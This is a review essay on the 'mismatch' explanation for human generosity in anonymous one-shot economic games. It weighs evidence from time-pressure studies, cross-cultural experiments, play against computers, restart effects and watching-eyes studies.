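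Suppose that an agent gives up 1 point by cooperating, that 80 percent of its games are repeated, and that cooperating is the better choice in those. If the agent cooperates on impulse, deliberating helps it only in one-shot games, where it can save 1 point by defecting. Deliberating is therefore worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points on average. Suppose also that deliberating uses up between 0 and 1 point, with every amount equally likely. The agent should then deliberate only when this takes less than 0.2 points, which happens in a fifth of its games. It will therefore cooperate in 80 percent of one-shot games, even though deliberating would have shown it that defecting was better.

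Agents that defect on impulse have less to gain from deliberating. If such an agent deliberates and finds that a game is repeated, cooperating helps only if its partner cooperates too, and a partner of the same type cooperates only if it has also deliberated. When repeated games are rare, the agents that do best in the model always defect and never deliberate.

A laboratory game is a hard case for this account because players can find out which game they are in with little more effort than reading the instructions. To explain generosity in the laboratory, the account must also include the effort of working out what the instructions imply and acting on it. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* shows that selection can favour the opposite impulse under other assumptions about the effort required, so only experiments can establish which impulse people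 have.

### Ten seconds to decide

In 2012, Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak had groups of four play a one-shot public goods game. Some players had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten seconds. The players under time pressure contributed more. Two years later, Rand and colleagues combined 15 of their own time-pressure studies, covering 6,910 decisions, and found the same pattern on average. It was weaker among people who had often taken part in such experiments, as one would expect if experience of one-shot games weakens the habit of cooperating.

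Rand (2016), in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, then pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants in which experimenters had encouraged either intuition or deliberation. People encouraged to use intuition cooperated 17.3 percent more than those encouraged to deliberate in games where cooperating could not benefit a selfish player, but there was no significant difference in games where it could. Both results match the hypothesis.

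However, the time-pressure results depend on how researchers treat people who miss the deadline. In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a preregistered replication by 21 laboratories. About 66 percent of the players under time pressure missed the ten-second deadline, while 7.5 percent of those told to wait answered too early. Among players who kept to the time limits, those under time pressure contributed 10.4 percentage points more of their money than those told to wait. When the researchers counted everyone, those under time pressure contributed 0.4 points less.

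Leaving out players who miss the deadline can create a difference in contributions even if time pressure does nothing. Suppose a third of people are naturally quick and contribute 60 percent of their money, while the rest are slow and contribute 50 percent. With everyone included, both groups average about 53 percent. If researchers drop the slow people from the time-pressure group but keep them in the other, the averages become 60 and 53 percent. Including latecomers dilutes any real effect, but if time pressure had raised contributions by 10.4 points in the third of players who met the deadline, the whole group's average should still have risen by about 3.5 points.

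In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants. They found that intuition had a small positive effect on cooperation, but they could not detect it after excluding six experiments that had asked players to rely on emotion rather than reason. Players may also have taken that request as a hint that the experimenter hoped for generosity, so these six experiments are weak evidence of a habit of cooperating.

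Later attempts to improve the tests have produced conflicting results. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) addressed the problem of missed deadlines and found support for the hypothesis. But in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions and weak social heuristics* (2021), the same researchers and Simon Gächter reported selfish intuitions and only weak social heuristics. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, a distracting mental task reduced both cooperation and punishment. If people punished out of an automatic habit, distraction should not have made them punish less.

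*Rethinking spontaneous giving* offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. In that study, extreme time pressure and mental exhaustion made people more selfish, whereas earlier studies had used milder pressure. The researchers speculate that applying a habit takes some thought, because a person must first recognize that the new situation resembles a familiar one, and a player in too great a hurry would not notice the resemblance. This is possible, but unless someone specifies in advance how much pressure is too much, either result would fit the hypothesis.

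The evidence no longer supports a general claim that people cooperate more when they decide quickly. The mismatch argument does not depend on this claim, because a learned rule may survive reflection. For example, a responder offended by a low offer may still be offended an hour later. But the replications weaken the idea that laboratory players would behave selfishly if they took time to think.

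### Changing what people are used to

A more direct test is to change people's experience and see whether they then play one-shot games differently. Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand did this in their 2016 paper *Habits of Virtue*. Their subjects first played a series of prisoner's dilemmas. For some, each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. For others the chance was 1/8, and most games ended after one round. Cooperation became common in the long games but not in the short ones. When all the subjects then played one-shot games, those who had played the long games were more generous, more trusting and more willing to punish selfishness. The difference was greatest among people who tended to rely on heuristics.

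Here the experimenters controlled part of the experience that shaped the subjects' behavior, so the result is good evidence that experience of repeated dealings can carry over into one-shot games. But the subjects may have learned something about other people rather than acquired a habit. Someone who has just met many cooperative players has reason to expect the next one to cooperate, and a conditional cooperator would respond by giving more. This explains the greater trust well, but the greater willingness to punish less well. The result also can't show how long the habits of a lifetime would last in the laboratory, because any habits the subjects acquired were formed in a single session.

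In an article for Evonomics, Bear and Rand argue, as a lesson for policy from this research, that institutions which make cooperation advantageous lead people to cooperate by default, even in situations where cooperating does not benefit them. Wardil, Silva and da Silva (2019), however, suggest in *Positive interactions may decrease cooperation in social dilemma experiments* that people may become less cooperative after being in an environment where cooperation yielded high returns. Perhaps the players they studied had learned to look for high returns and saw that the new game offered less.

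Habits from daily life may also matter most at the beginning of an interaction. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* reports that people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas cooperated more at the start of each new game and then adjusted to what their partners did. This suggests that experience from daily life sets people's first move, while their later moves soon depend more on what happens in the game.

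### Collections for schools and unwanted gifts

If people learn their rules from the society they live in, their play should resemble local institutions. The games that anthropologists ran in 15 small-scale societies test this broadly. Joseph Henrich and colleagues published the combined results in 2005 and concluded that play often reflected everyday patterns of interaction. Individual characteristics such as age, sex and wealth did not consistently explain it.

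The Orma, who herd livestock in Kenya, contributed generously in a public goods game. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger described the game to her research assistants, they immediately recognized it as "the harambee game", after the Swahili word for village collections that pay for projects such as a school. The community strictly enforces contributions to a real harambee, but nobody could punish free-riders in the game. Ensminger suggests that the Orma trusted one another to contribute because they associated the game with harambee.

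Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, proposers in the ultimatum game often offered more than half of the money, and responders often refused these offers. In both societies, a person who accepts a gift, even an unsolicited one, must repay it when the giver chooses and is in a subordinate position until then. Refusing a large gift is sensible under this custom, but in an anonymous game it only loses money, since the giver cannot identify the debtor. A dislike of unfair treatment would explain refusals of low offers but not refusals of offers above half.

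Researchers can often find a local custom that fits a result after the fact. The Orma case is stronger than most because the assistants linked the game to a custom as soon as they heard the rules. Such links explain a society's overall behaviour better than they explain differences among its members. People in the same village share its institutions, yet some give much more than others, and among the Tsimane of Bolivia, what people shared in daily life did not predict what they gave in games.

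In *Economic Man—or Straw Man?*, the economist Ken Binmore sees the results from the 15 societies as support for ordinary game theory. He begins from the folk theorem, which concerns games that the same players repeat indefinitely. The theorem shows that if players have no secrets from each other and care enough about the future, any arrangement they might agree to under an enforceable contract can also be a Nash equilibrium without one. Each player keeps to the arrangement because the others would respond to a breach. Societies can settle on different arrangements, just as the French drive on the right and the English on the left.

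On this view, people who enter an unfamiliar laboratory game begin with the equilibrium they know from home. Contributing is in the Orma's interest in the repeated game they play every day, so explaining why they contributed does not require assuming a taste for fairness. Binmore expects them to stop contributing once they learn that the laboratory game is different.

### Why contributions fall

Students in public goods games at first contribute an average of 40 to 60 percent of their money. According to findings Binmore cites, about 90 percent of them end up free-riding if they play repeatedly with new partners each time. He takes this as evidence that people learn the game they are actually playing. The experiments in the small-scale societies could not show such learning, because the subjects probably never played the same game twice.

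Binmore makes a similar prediction about life outside the laboratory. The Ache of Paraguay used to live by hunting and gathering. In a somewhat idealized description of their custom, everyone contributed what they could and received what they needed. They have since had to take up farming. Binmore expects that free-riders will undermine the old custom and that norms of private property will replace it. The field reports available in 2005 did not show clearly how much of this had happened.

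In the ultimatum game, people do not seem to learn in this way. Binmore argues that this is because players who start with a customary division are already at or near an equilibrium of the new game, since any division can be an equilibrium. In a simulation by Binmore, John Gale and Larry Samuelson, proposers began by offering about $33 out of $40 and eventually offered $10. But offers took about 60,000 periods to change significantly, whereas experimenters commonly regard about ten rounds as ample time to learn. The simulation can therefore explain why generous offers persist in the laboratory. It does not support the textbook prediction that proposers will offer one cent, since they still offered a quarter of the money at the end.

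Ernst Fehr and others explain the fall in contributions to public goods differently. They think that players understand the game from the beginning and that most are conditional cooperators. These players start out optimistic, discover that some people are free-riding, and contribute less in response. In support of this view, Kurzban (2001) notes that players' contributions correlate well with what they expect others to contribute.

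Players may be learning about the game, as Binmore thinks, or about each other, as Fehr thinks. Ordinary experiments cannot separate these explanations because players see both their own earnings and others' contributions after each round. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, therefore varied what players saw. Their 616 subjects at the University of Lausanne played nine rounds in fixed groups of four.

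Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent among players who saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent among players who saw only what others had contributed. The second group's contributions did not fall significantly faster than those of players who received no information. Contributions fell faster when players saw both earnings and contributions than when they saw contributions alone, even though a player who understood the rules could have worked out their earnings from the contributions.

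These results favour Binmore's explanation, although they do not exclude Fehr's. The estimated effect of seeing others' contributions was imprecise, so a modest effect remains possible. A selfish player might also have contributed early to encourage the others, because the groups stayed together. Still, conditional cooperators who understood the game seem unlikely to react so strongly to figures they could have calculated themselves.

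### Giving money to computers

Burton-Chellew and Guérin also had every subject play one round with three computers before the main game. The subjects knew that the computers would contribute at random and that no other person would gain or lose. Still, 82 percent contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 percent. After the main game, they contributed less to the computers, between 27 and 35 percent depending on what information they had received.

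*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a larger experiment, with 845 participants, that compared how the same people behaved towards humans and computers. Participants stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. They played one-shot games and clicked a button to confirm that they understood when they were playing only with computers.

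| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free-riders | 10% | 17% |

Only 7 percent of participants cooperated conditionally with humans and gave nothing to computers, as a fair-minded person who understood the game would. Nine percent gave nothing to either, and 65 percent cooperated conditionally with both. Participants had to give a separate answer for each possible average, which may itself encourage people to vary their contributions. Still, the results make it hard to treat conditional cooperation with humans as straightforward evidence of a concern for fairness.

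People who contribute in games with computers may be following a habit, or they may misunderstand how the payoffs work. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a player who wanted to earn as much as possible should take others' contributions into account, only 25 percent correctly answered no. They suggest that players may mistake the game for one in which the best contribution depends on what others do, such as a project that succeeds only if the group raises enough money. Such projects may be more common in daily life. This would also be a generalization error, but players would be misapplying a rule about how group projects work rather than one about how to treat other people.

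According to the habit explanation, people are so used to cooperating that they do so even with a machine. The researchers who ran the larger experiment consider this less likely than confusion, since their subjects read dry technical instructions and saw nothing lifelike. They add that if habit can lead people to cooperate with computers, it could equally lead them to cooperate with strangers in one-shot games. In that case, contributions to strangers would not reliably measure how much people care about others, which is close to the conclusion of the mismatch argument.

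Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, disagree that confusion is so important. They required subjects to answer every quiz question correctly before playing, and afterwards found that only 2.5 to 4 percent misunderstood the game. Subjects contributed more to humans than to computers. Wang and colleagues explain contributions to humans by social preferences, but suggest that social norms may be the main motive for contributing to computers. People who follow a norm when it can help nobody are applying a rule outside the situations it was made for, so the explanation for contributions to computers supports the mismatch argument.

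Critics doubt that the quiz removed confusion. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of subjects in one of the two studies passed the quiz and then answered wrongly when asked whether the best contribution depends on what others contribute. Wang and colleagues measured understanding by asking how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others contribute 30 units. A subject can know the answer is zero and still believe, for example, that contributing would influence what others do in the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that there was no comparison group with an easier quiz, and that subjects still gave substantial amounts to computers. In their *Reply to Strømland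 et al*, Wang and colleagues maintain that experimenters should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

Explaining the incentives to players does not seem to change their behaviour much. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some players which strategies maximize individual and group income. These players contributed about as much as players who were not told. If people contributed simply because they did not know which strategy would earn them the most, the explanation should have reduced contributions.

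Habit could account for both this result and the Lausanne experiment, because people often keep doing what they are used to until they notice the consequences. But a person who cares about fairness would also ignore advice on how to earn more. To distinguish habit from concern for fairness, experimenters could tell everyone which strategy earns the most and then show only some players their earnings. Players who understand the game and care about fairness should behave the same way in both groups, while players acting out of habit should change sooner if they see what it costs them.

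### Starting again

If an experimenter unexpectedly restarts a public goods game after contributions have fallen, contributions briefly rise again. This restart effect is hard to explain if contributions fell because players gradually learned that contributing loses money, since they should not forget this when a new game begins. It seems easier to explain if players are conditional cooperators, who contribute when they expect others to, and who hope that others will also make a fresh start.

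Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, reproduced the restart effect. It disappeared when players could not see each other's contributions, but still occurred when they knew their partners were computers programmed to replicate human decisions. Burton-Chellew concludes that players are self-interested and contribute in order to influence others, but misunderstand how the game pays.

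The result with hidden contributions is less decisive than this conclusion suggests, because conditional cooperators also have less reason to start again if they cannot show their goodwill or see anyone else's. Fehr's explanation fits the rebound with computers less well, since computers cannot benefit from a fresh start. A habit of being generous at the start of anything new would explain that rebound, but it should also produce one when contributions are hidden, unless the habit depends on being seen.

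Cooperation also falls and recovers outside the laboratory. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 borrowing groups in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group, usually of five people, took out a loan together, and all its members lost access to further credit if the group did not repay in full. Among groups that took another loan, the share of the monthly instalment paid on time fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month. It rose by 4.24 points at the start of a new loan, when staff reminded borrowers of their responsibilities. The decline became faster with each new loan.

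These borrowers had been through the same arrangement before, so learning how it works is a poor explanation for the repeated falls and recoveries. In interviews, they described group members as having become "relaxed", "lethargic" or "tired of paying". They knew each other and risked losing future loans, which makes their situation very different from an anonymous one-shot game. But if motivation can fade even when cooperating is in people's long-term interest, a fall in contributions in the laboratory does not necessarily mean that players are correcting a mistake.

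## Whether players register that a game is anonymous and one-shot

Most players change their behaviour as soon as the experimenter changes the chance of meeting again or of gaining a reputation. If they were applying a rule from daily life without noticing that the laboratory is different, they would treat a stranger they will never meet again just like a lasting partner. Fehr and Henrich rest much of their case against the mismatch argument on these changes in behaviour, which count against its third premise, that anonymous one-shot games trigger the rules of ordinary social life.

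### Lasting partners and useful reputations

Simon Gächter and Armin Falk ran a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player saw the first player's choice and both could choose how much to cooperate. In one version, each first player met ten second players, once each. In the other, the same two people played ten rounds together. Second players cooperated much more when they kept the same partner.

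Public goods experiments show the same difference. In one by Fehr and Gächter, players could pay to punish individual members of their group. They contributed 95 percent of their money in repeated games and 60 to 70 percent in one-shot games. After one-shot sessions, subjects often complained to Fehr that it is hard to establish trust with someone they deal with only once.

Players respond just as quickly to the chance to build a reputation. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, report an experiment in which responders played ten ultimatum games in each of two conditions, always with a new proposer and 10 units of money to divide. In every game, the responder stated the smallest amount they would accept. In the baseline condition, proposers knew nothing about the responder's past. In the reputation condition, they could see which offers the responder had refused,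 so a responder who refused low offers could expect better ones later.

Responders who began in the baseline condition demanded about 3 units on average, then more than 4 as soon as they could gain a reputation. When the reputation condition came first, demands fell immediately after it ended. Of the 94 responders, 82 percent demanded more in the reputation condition, and the others demanded about the same in both.

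People also help more if others will hear about it. In an experiment that Fehr and Fischbacher review, donors could help someone who could never return the favour. Donors helped in 74 percent of cases when they could gain a reputation for helping, and in 37 percent when they could not.

### Refusing when it hurts the proposer

Urs Fischbacher, Christina Fong and Fehr found that responders in the ultimatum game refuse low offers less often when rivals could accept them. A lone responder refused an offer of 20 percent with probability 0.8, while each of five competing responders refused it with probability 0.15. Proposers took advantage of this, and responders' average share fell from about 40 percent with one responder to 20 percent with two and 15 percent with five.

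The fall in refusals depended entirely on what responders expected their rivals to do. Those who thought all the others would refuse a greedy offer refused it as often as lone responders did. The cost of refusing can't explain this pattern. Suppose the offer is $2 out of $10 and goes to a random responder among those who accept. If four rivals accept, a fifth responder who accepts has a one in five chance of $2, worth 40 cents on average. If all four refuse, accepting brings $2 for certain. Responders therefore refused readily when refusing cost them $2 and hurt the proposer, but seldom when it cost 40 cents and hurt nobody.

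Players also respond to costs when they can reward or punish a partner directly. When Fehr, Gächter and Georg Kirchsteiger made rewarding and punishing five times as expensive, first movers immediately did less of both, and second movers, who expected this, cooperated less. Subjects in such experiments are paid only at the end of the session, so they must have understood the new costs from the instructions rather than learned them by losing money.

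Fehr and Henrich draw another objection to the mismatch argument from the experiment with rivals. They argue that people's ancestors probably seldom played either version of the ultimatum game, so a mind that can't tell one-shot from repeated games should not notice the subtler difference that rivals make. But rivals are a familiar part of bargaining. People who hold out for a better price while others are ready to pay learn that refusing may achieve nothing. A guarantee that two people will never meet again has no counterpart in daily life, so a person could respond well to rivals but badly to the guarantee.

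If players are applying a rule from daily life, that rule must take account of lasting partners, reputations, costs and whether a refusal will hurt the other person.

### What players said they believed

A defender of the mismatch argument can accept all this and reply that players never fully believe they are anonymous. On this view, they suspect from the start that their choices may have consequences, and they suspect it more strongly when the experimenter introduces repetition or reputation.

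Fehr and Henrich tested this reply by questioning 120 subjects after anonymous one-shot public goods experiments. To make it easy to admit doubts, they explained that instructions are sometimes imprecise and that participants sometimes forget or don't believe parts of them. Subjects then answered yes or no to two statements: that they had assumed they would meet three new people in every period, and that they had assumed the other participants would not learn their identities. Ninety-six percent said they had believed both.

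This is good evidence that few subjects thought the experimenters were lying. But small doubts don't show up in yes-or-no answers. Someone who saw a 10 percent chance of meeting a partner again would probably answer yes, and in the model of Delton and colleagues even a chance this small can make cooperation the better choice. The statements were also only about the other participants, so we can't tell from the answers whether subjects cared what the experimenter would think.

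A sincerely stated belief may not be what drives a person's choice. Fehr and Henrich object that appeals to unconscious mechanisms are hard to refute, because defenders can always replace a refuted version with another. They also find it implausible that players would reason consciously about new rules while an inaccessible mechanism produced the rest of their behaviour.

Fehr and Henrich's own discussion of disgust suggests how players could respond sensibly to every change in the rules and still give something when giving brings them nothing. The psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues gave people some fudge and then offered them more, shaped like either a disc or faeces. Most people refused the faeces-shaped piece, although they knew it was the same fudge. Fehr and Henrich bet that people would eat it for a fairly small sum, such as $20, and would want far more money to eat real faeces.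 They are probably right, but people would eat the disc without being paid. Knowing what the object is reduces the disgust without removing it, and generosity may work in the same way.

Anger also depends on the relationship. Fehr and Henrich asked 172 students whether they felt angrier when a long-term partner cheated them than when a stranger did, and about 80 percent reported much stronger anger at the partner. People may still feel some anger at a stranger, though, and that may be enough to make a responder refuse $2.

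### Slope and intercept

The disagreement is easier to see on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the chance, according to the instructions, that a player's choice will have later consequences, because the partners will meet again or others will hear of it. The vertical axis shows how much the player gives. The anonymous one-shot game is at the left edge, where that chance is zero.

A player who follows a blunt rule of generosity gives the same large amount whatever the chance of consequences. A player who cares only about money and believes the instructions gives nothing when there is no chance of consequences, and starts giving only when that chance is high enough to make it worthwhile. Real players, on average, give well above zero even when there is no chance of consequences and give more as the chance rises, so they fit neither pattern.

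Fehr and Henrich's evidence shows that players respond strongly to incentives. The mismatch argument is mainly about how players behave when they can't build a reputation. In the reputation experiment, responders demanded a little over 1 unit more when a reputation was possible, but they still demanded about 3 units when it was not. The chance of a reputation doubled the rate of helping, but donors helped in more than a third of their decisions even without it.

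Fehr and Fischbacher attribute the rise in cooperation with the stated chance of consequences to selfish motives, and the cooperation that remains when that chance is zero to altruistic ones. A mismatch between the game and daily life can produce the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player's sense of the chance of consequences is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.8 on the chance stated in the instructions and 0.2 on the chance in daily life, which is 0.9. If the stated chance is zero, the player feels it to be 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it is 1, the player feels it to be 0.98. Players who find cooperation worthwhile above a chance of 0.1 will cooperate in both games, while those who require 0.5 will cooperate only in the second. Average cooperation then rises with the stated chance but does not start at zero.

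Neither the slope nor the height of the intercept can therefore distinguish a mismatch from a real concern for fairness, so researchers have to find out what changes the intercept. If players give because they still feel that someone may find out, they should give more when the experimenter adds a sign of being watched, even though they know that no one is watching, and less when the experimenter removes such signs. If they give because they care about fairness, adding such a sign should make no difference.

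Some dictators seem to worry about an audience that can't identify them. *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game* notes that a number of studies let dictators pay a small fee to leave the game, and that some do. Suppose a dictator with $10 pays $1 to leave, and the recipient never learns about the decision. The dictator could have stayed and kept all $10, or given away $1 and kept the same $9. Leaving is hard to explain unless the dictator minds what the recipient would think or feel. The dictator may be protecting a reputation even though none can form, or may not want to disappoint someone.

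### Eyes on a screen

In 2005, Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler tested whether a false sign of being watched affects how people give. They ran five dictator games and put a pair of stylized eyes on the background of some players' screens. Many more dictators gave something when they saw the eyes, although the image did not reduce their anonymity. Haley and Fessler also gave some players earmuffs that blocked out the sounds of other people. These players seemed to give less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

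Burnham, who with Johnson had argued that strong reciprocity is maladaptive, published a similar test with Brian Hare in 2007. Their subjects played six rounds of a public goods game in groups of four and never played with the same person twice. Half saw pictures of Kismet, a robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that is obviously not human apart from its eyes. They contributed 29 percent more than the others. Neither selfishness nor concern for other players' earnings explains this effect.

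In the best-known test outside the laboratory, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts changed the picture on a notice that asked people at a university to pay for their coffee and milk. The money went into an honesty box, so nobody collected it in person. People paid more in most of the weeks when the notice showed eyes than in the weeks when it showed flowers.

Fehr and Schneider (2007), in *Implicit Reputation Cues and Strong Reciprocity*, pointed out two gaps in these experiments. They didn't test reciprocity, because a dictator has nothing to reciprocate, and they had no condition in which players could build a real reputation, so nobody could compare its effect with that of the eyes. Fehr and Schneider ran a trust game with 288 participants, who played ten rounds with randomly changing partners. The sender passed 1, 4, 7 or 10 points, which the experimenters quadrupled. The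 receiver then returned nothing, the amount the sender had passed, or enough to make both players' earnings equal. Some receivers saw a neutral background on their screen and others saw eyespots. In a third condition, senders could see what the receiver had returned to earlier partners.

| Condition | Average share returned | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral background | 22.7% | Return nothing |
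| Eyespots | 18.9% | Return nothing |
| Real reputation | 42.1% | Make earnings equal |

Returns were slightly lower with the eyes, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 54 receivers in each of the first two conditions, the experiment could have missed an increase of about five percentage points, but it was very unlikely to miss one close to the 19 points that a real reputation added.

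Players in a trust game may be too focused on their partner to notice a picture of eyes. *Images of Eyes Enhance Investments in a Real-Life Public Good*, a field study by Francey and Bergmüller (2012) that did find an effect, offers this explanation. It notes that most positive results come from situations in which people pay into a common pot, and others from dictator games, where the recipient does nothing. If the explanation is right, the eyes can't help to explain why people repay trust or punish unfairness, since both are responses to a partner.

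### Pooling the studies

Nettle and colleagues (2013) combined seven dictator-game studies with 887 people. Players who saw images of eyes were more likely to give something, with an odds ratio of 1.39, but they did not give more on average. If two-thirds of dictators normally give something, this effect would raise the share to about 74 percent. People who worry about looking mean might well behave this way, since even a small gift keeps them from being the one who gave nothing.

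Two larger analyses, which Stefanie Northover carried out with three colleagues in 2017 and summarizes for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, did not find even this effect. Artificial signs of being watched made no significant difference to the amount people gave in 26 experiments with 2,732 people, or to the proportion who gave anything in 27 experiments with 19,512 people.

Northover also lists studies in which eyes had an effect only under certain conditions. In one they affected men but not women. In others they had an effect only when the recipient belonged to the player's own group, when the image appeared briefly, when few people were around, or when many were. Researchers had rarely replicated any of these results. When a study finds no overall effect, researchers who look at enough subgroups will often find one by chance, so the fact that the conditions differ from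 study to study is a reason to doubt them. However, the two analyses did not account for these conditions, and Northover accepts that some may turn out to be real.

Nettle, who took part in many of the original studies, grants in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022) that the effect may be fragile and short-lived in economic games, but objects that the 2017 analysis of generosity left out field studies such as the one in the coffee room. This is a reasonable defence of using pictures of eyes to collect money for coffee, but it gives less support to the mismatch argument, which depends on the effect appearing when players know that nobody can see them. A colleague can walk into a coffee room at any time, so the picture may remind people of a real chance of being seen.

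Broader analyses give more support to the watching-eyes effect. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 people and found that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 percent. *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Ruibing Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 216 results from 91 articles on many kinds of behaviour and found a small but significant effect. On measures of degree, such as the amount given, the effect was 0.117 standard deviations, which means the average person who sees eyes would behave better than about 55 percent of people who don't. An experiment would need more than 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect this small, so we should expect failed replications with a few hundred people even if the effect is real.

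Recent experiments on economic games have mostly found that images of watching eyes have no effect, or the reverse of the effect the theory predicts. According to the Royal Society's *Behaviour not affected by feeling ‘watched’ when we know we are anonymous* (2012), people in an anonymous online dictator game gave more when they saw flowers than when they saw eyes. In *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game* (2026), Lv, Zhang and colleagues showed 516 people across two online studies either the Eye of Horus (an ancient Egyptian symbol) or a cloud. The picture had no consistent effect on offers or refusals. In the second study, 75 percent of proposers who saw the eye offered an equal split, compared with 89 percent of those who saw the cloud.

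The 2026 studies were not a demanding test of the theory, though. Partners could communicate before the offer, and proposers offered more than half of the money on average whichever picture they saw. This left little room for greater generosity, and responders had few insulting offers to refuse.

### What a picture of eyes can test

A failure to find an effect is inconclusive because players may already feel watched, as Price argued about laboratories full of other subjects and curious experimenters. If the room has already made players concerned about their reputation, a picture adds little. Even a real recording device may add nothing. In *Does eye-tracking have an effect on economic behavior?*, trust-game players whose eye movements were recorded neither sent nor returned more than players in ordinary sessions.

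The claim that players already feel watched in the laboratory is hard to test by adding signs of observation if neither a picture nor an eye tracker changes how they play. Fehr and Schneider's results also show that receivers had plenty of room to return more, since they did so when a reputation was at stake. A defender would have to say that a real reputation affects players through calculation, while the feeling of being watched affects them in some other way, and that the laboratory already produces the full effect of that feeling.

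Finding that pictures of eyes increase giving would not settle whether players feel watched either. The eyes might remind people of what they think is right without making them feel that anyone will find out what they do. Someone who sincerely cares about fairness could then give more after seeing the picture, just as someone who cares about health might eat less after seeing a mirror.

Removing signs that other people are present would be a better test, because it would still work if players already feel watched. Haley and Fessler did this in a small way by having players wear earmuffs. Double-blind procedures go further, but they remove a real observer, the experimenter, as well as the feeling of being observed. An ideal test would keep actual anonymity constant and vary only how much the setting resembles ordinary social life.

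Studies that show players images of eyes have so far given the mismatch argument little support. If these images affect behavior in anonymous games, the effect is probably small. A concern for reputation that barely responds to a face on the screen is a doubtful explanation for why receivers return a fifth of what they hold. This evidence counts mainly against versions of the argument in which players misread signs of being watched. People who learned a general habit of fairness, or who feel insulted by a low offer whether or not anyone is watching, would not necessarily respond to eyes at all.

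### Why some players give nothing

Everyone in a session reads the same instructions in the same room, yet some players are generous and others keep everything. In a public goods experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, about half of the subjects were conditional cooperators, while roughly 30 percent contributed nothing, regardless of what they expected others to do. Fehr and Fischbacher describe a game in which an onlooker with 50 units could pay to punish someone who had divided 100 units unfairly, and 55 percent of onlookers did so. Fehr and Henrich object that a rule inherited from a common past should lead everyone to the same mistake. Since onlookers also differed, the objection applies to punishing as well as giving.

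Some players give nothing because they are conditional cooperators who expect others to contribute nothing, not because they are selfish. But this does not explain the many second movers who see that their partner has been generous and still return nothing.

People may differ in how much weight they give the instructions. In the example with invented numbers, a player who trusts them completely feels no chance of consequences in an anonymous one-shot game and keeps the money, but would cooperate if a reputation were at stake. Many people in Fehr and Schneider's trust game behaved this way. When senders could see receivers' records, almost all receivers returned less in the last three rounds than they had before, because a good reputation would soon be worthless. Returns did not drop at the end when senders couldn't see the records.

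These receivers clearly understood the game, but their behaviour fits equally well with the view that some people care about fairness and others only about money. If generosity comes from not fully registering the situation, players who keep the money should be better than generous players at explaining why their choice can have no consequences, or should have more experience of one-shot games. If it comes from caring about fairness, generous players should understand the game just as well.

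Differences in upbringing could also produce different rules, since people who grow up among reliable partners have more reason to learn generosity. This is a plausible explanation for differences between societies, but the results from the Tsimane count against it for differences within a society.

Selection also does not have to give everyone the same rule. If nearly everyone is trustworthy, people have little reason to be careful, and a few cheats can do well. As cheats become more common, people grow more careful and cheating becomes less successful, so a population can settle at a mixture of trustworthy people and cheats. The mismatch argument would then apply only to the generous people. It is compatible with such a mixture but does not predict the proportions.

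Fehr and Henrich's own theory has the same difficulty. If strong reciprocity spread because it benefited groups, the theory must also explain why about half of the players lack it. They also observe that the proportion of reciprocators depends on the cost of reciprocating, and that experimenters could almost certainly eliminate reciprocity by making it expensive enough. Someone who returns a favour when it costs $2 may therefore not do so when it costs $50, and would count as a reciprocator in one experiment and as selfish in another. Players probably differ by degree in how much they will give up, which fits a shared rule better than a division into two kinds of people would.

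## Error, preference or useful commitment

Even if people follow a rule from daily life in the laboratory, they are not necessarily making a mistake. The mismatch argument shows at most that kindness and punishment lose money in anonymous one-shot games. To call them errors, one must also say what the players should have been trying to achieve.

### A mistake by which standard?

Suppose a responder refuses $2 out of $10 in an anonymous one-shot ultimatum game. If the aim is to earn money, this is a mistake, because the responder leaves with nothing instead of $2. But the experimenter chose that aim, and few people care only about earning money. Giving $2 to charity would also be a mistake by that standard.

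Biologists who call such behaviour maladaptive, as Burnham and Johnson do, are judging it by reproductive success. Losing $2 has almost no effect on how many children a person has, so a single refusal is at most a tiny error by this standard. Biologists are more interested in whether people with a tendency to refuse leave more descendants than people without it. They would leave fewer in a world of anonymous one-shot games and perhaps more in a world of repeated dealings. Either way, hardly anyone refuses or accepts money to have more descendants, so the responder has no reason to regret falling short of this standard.

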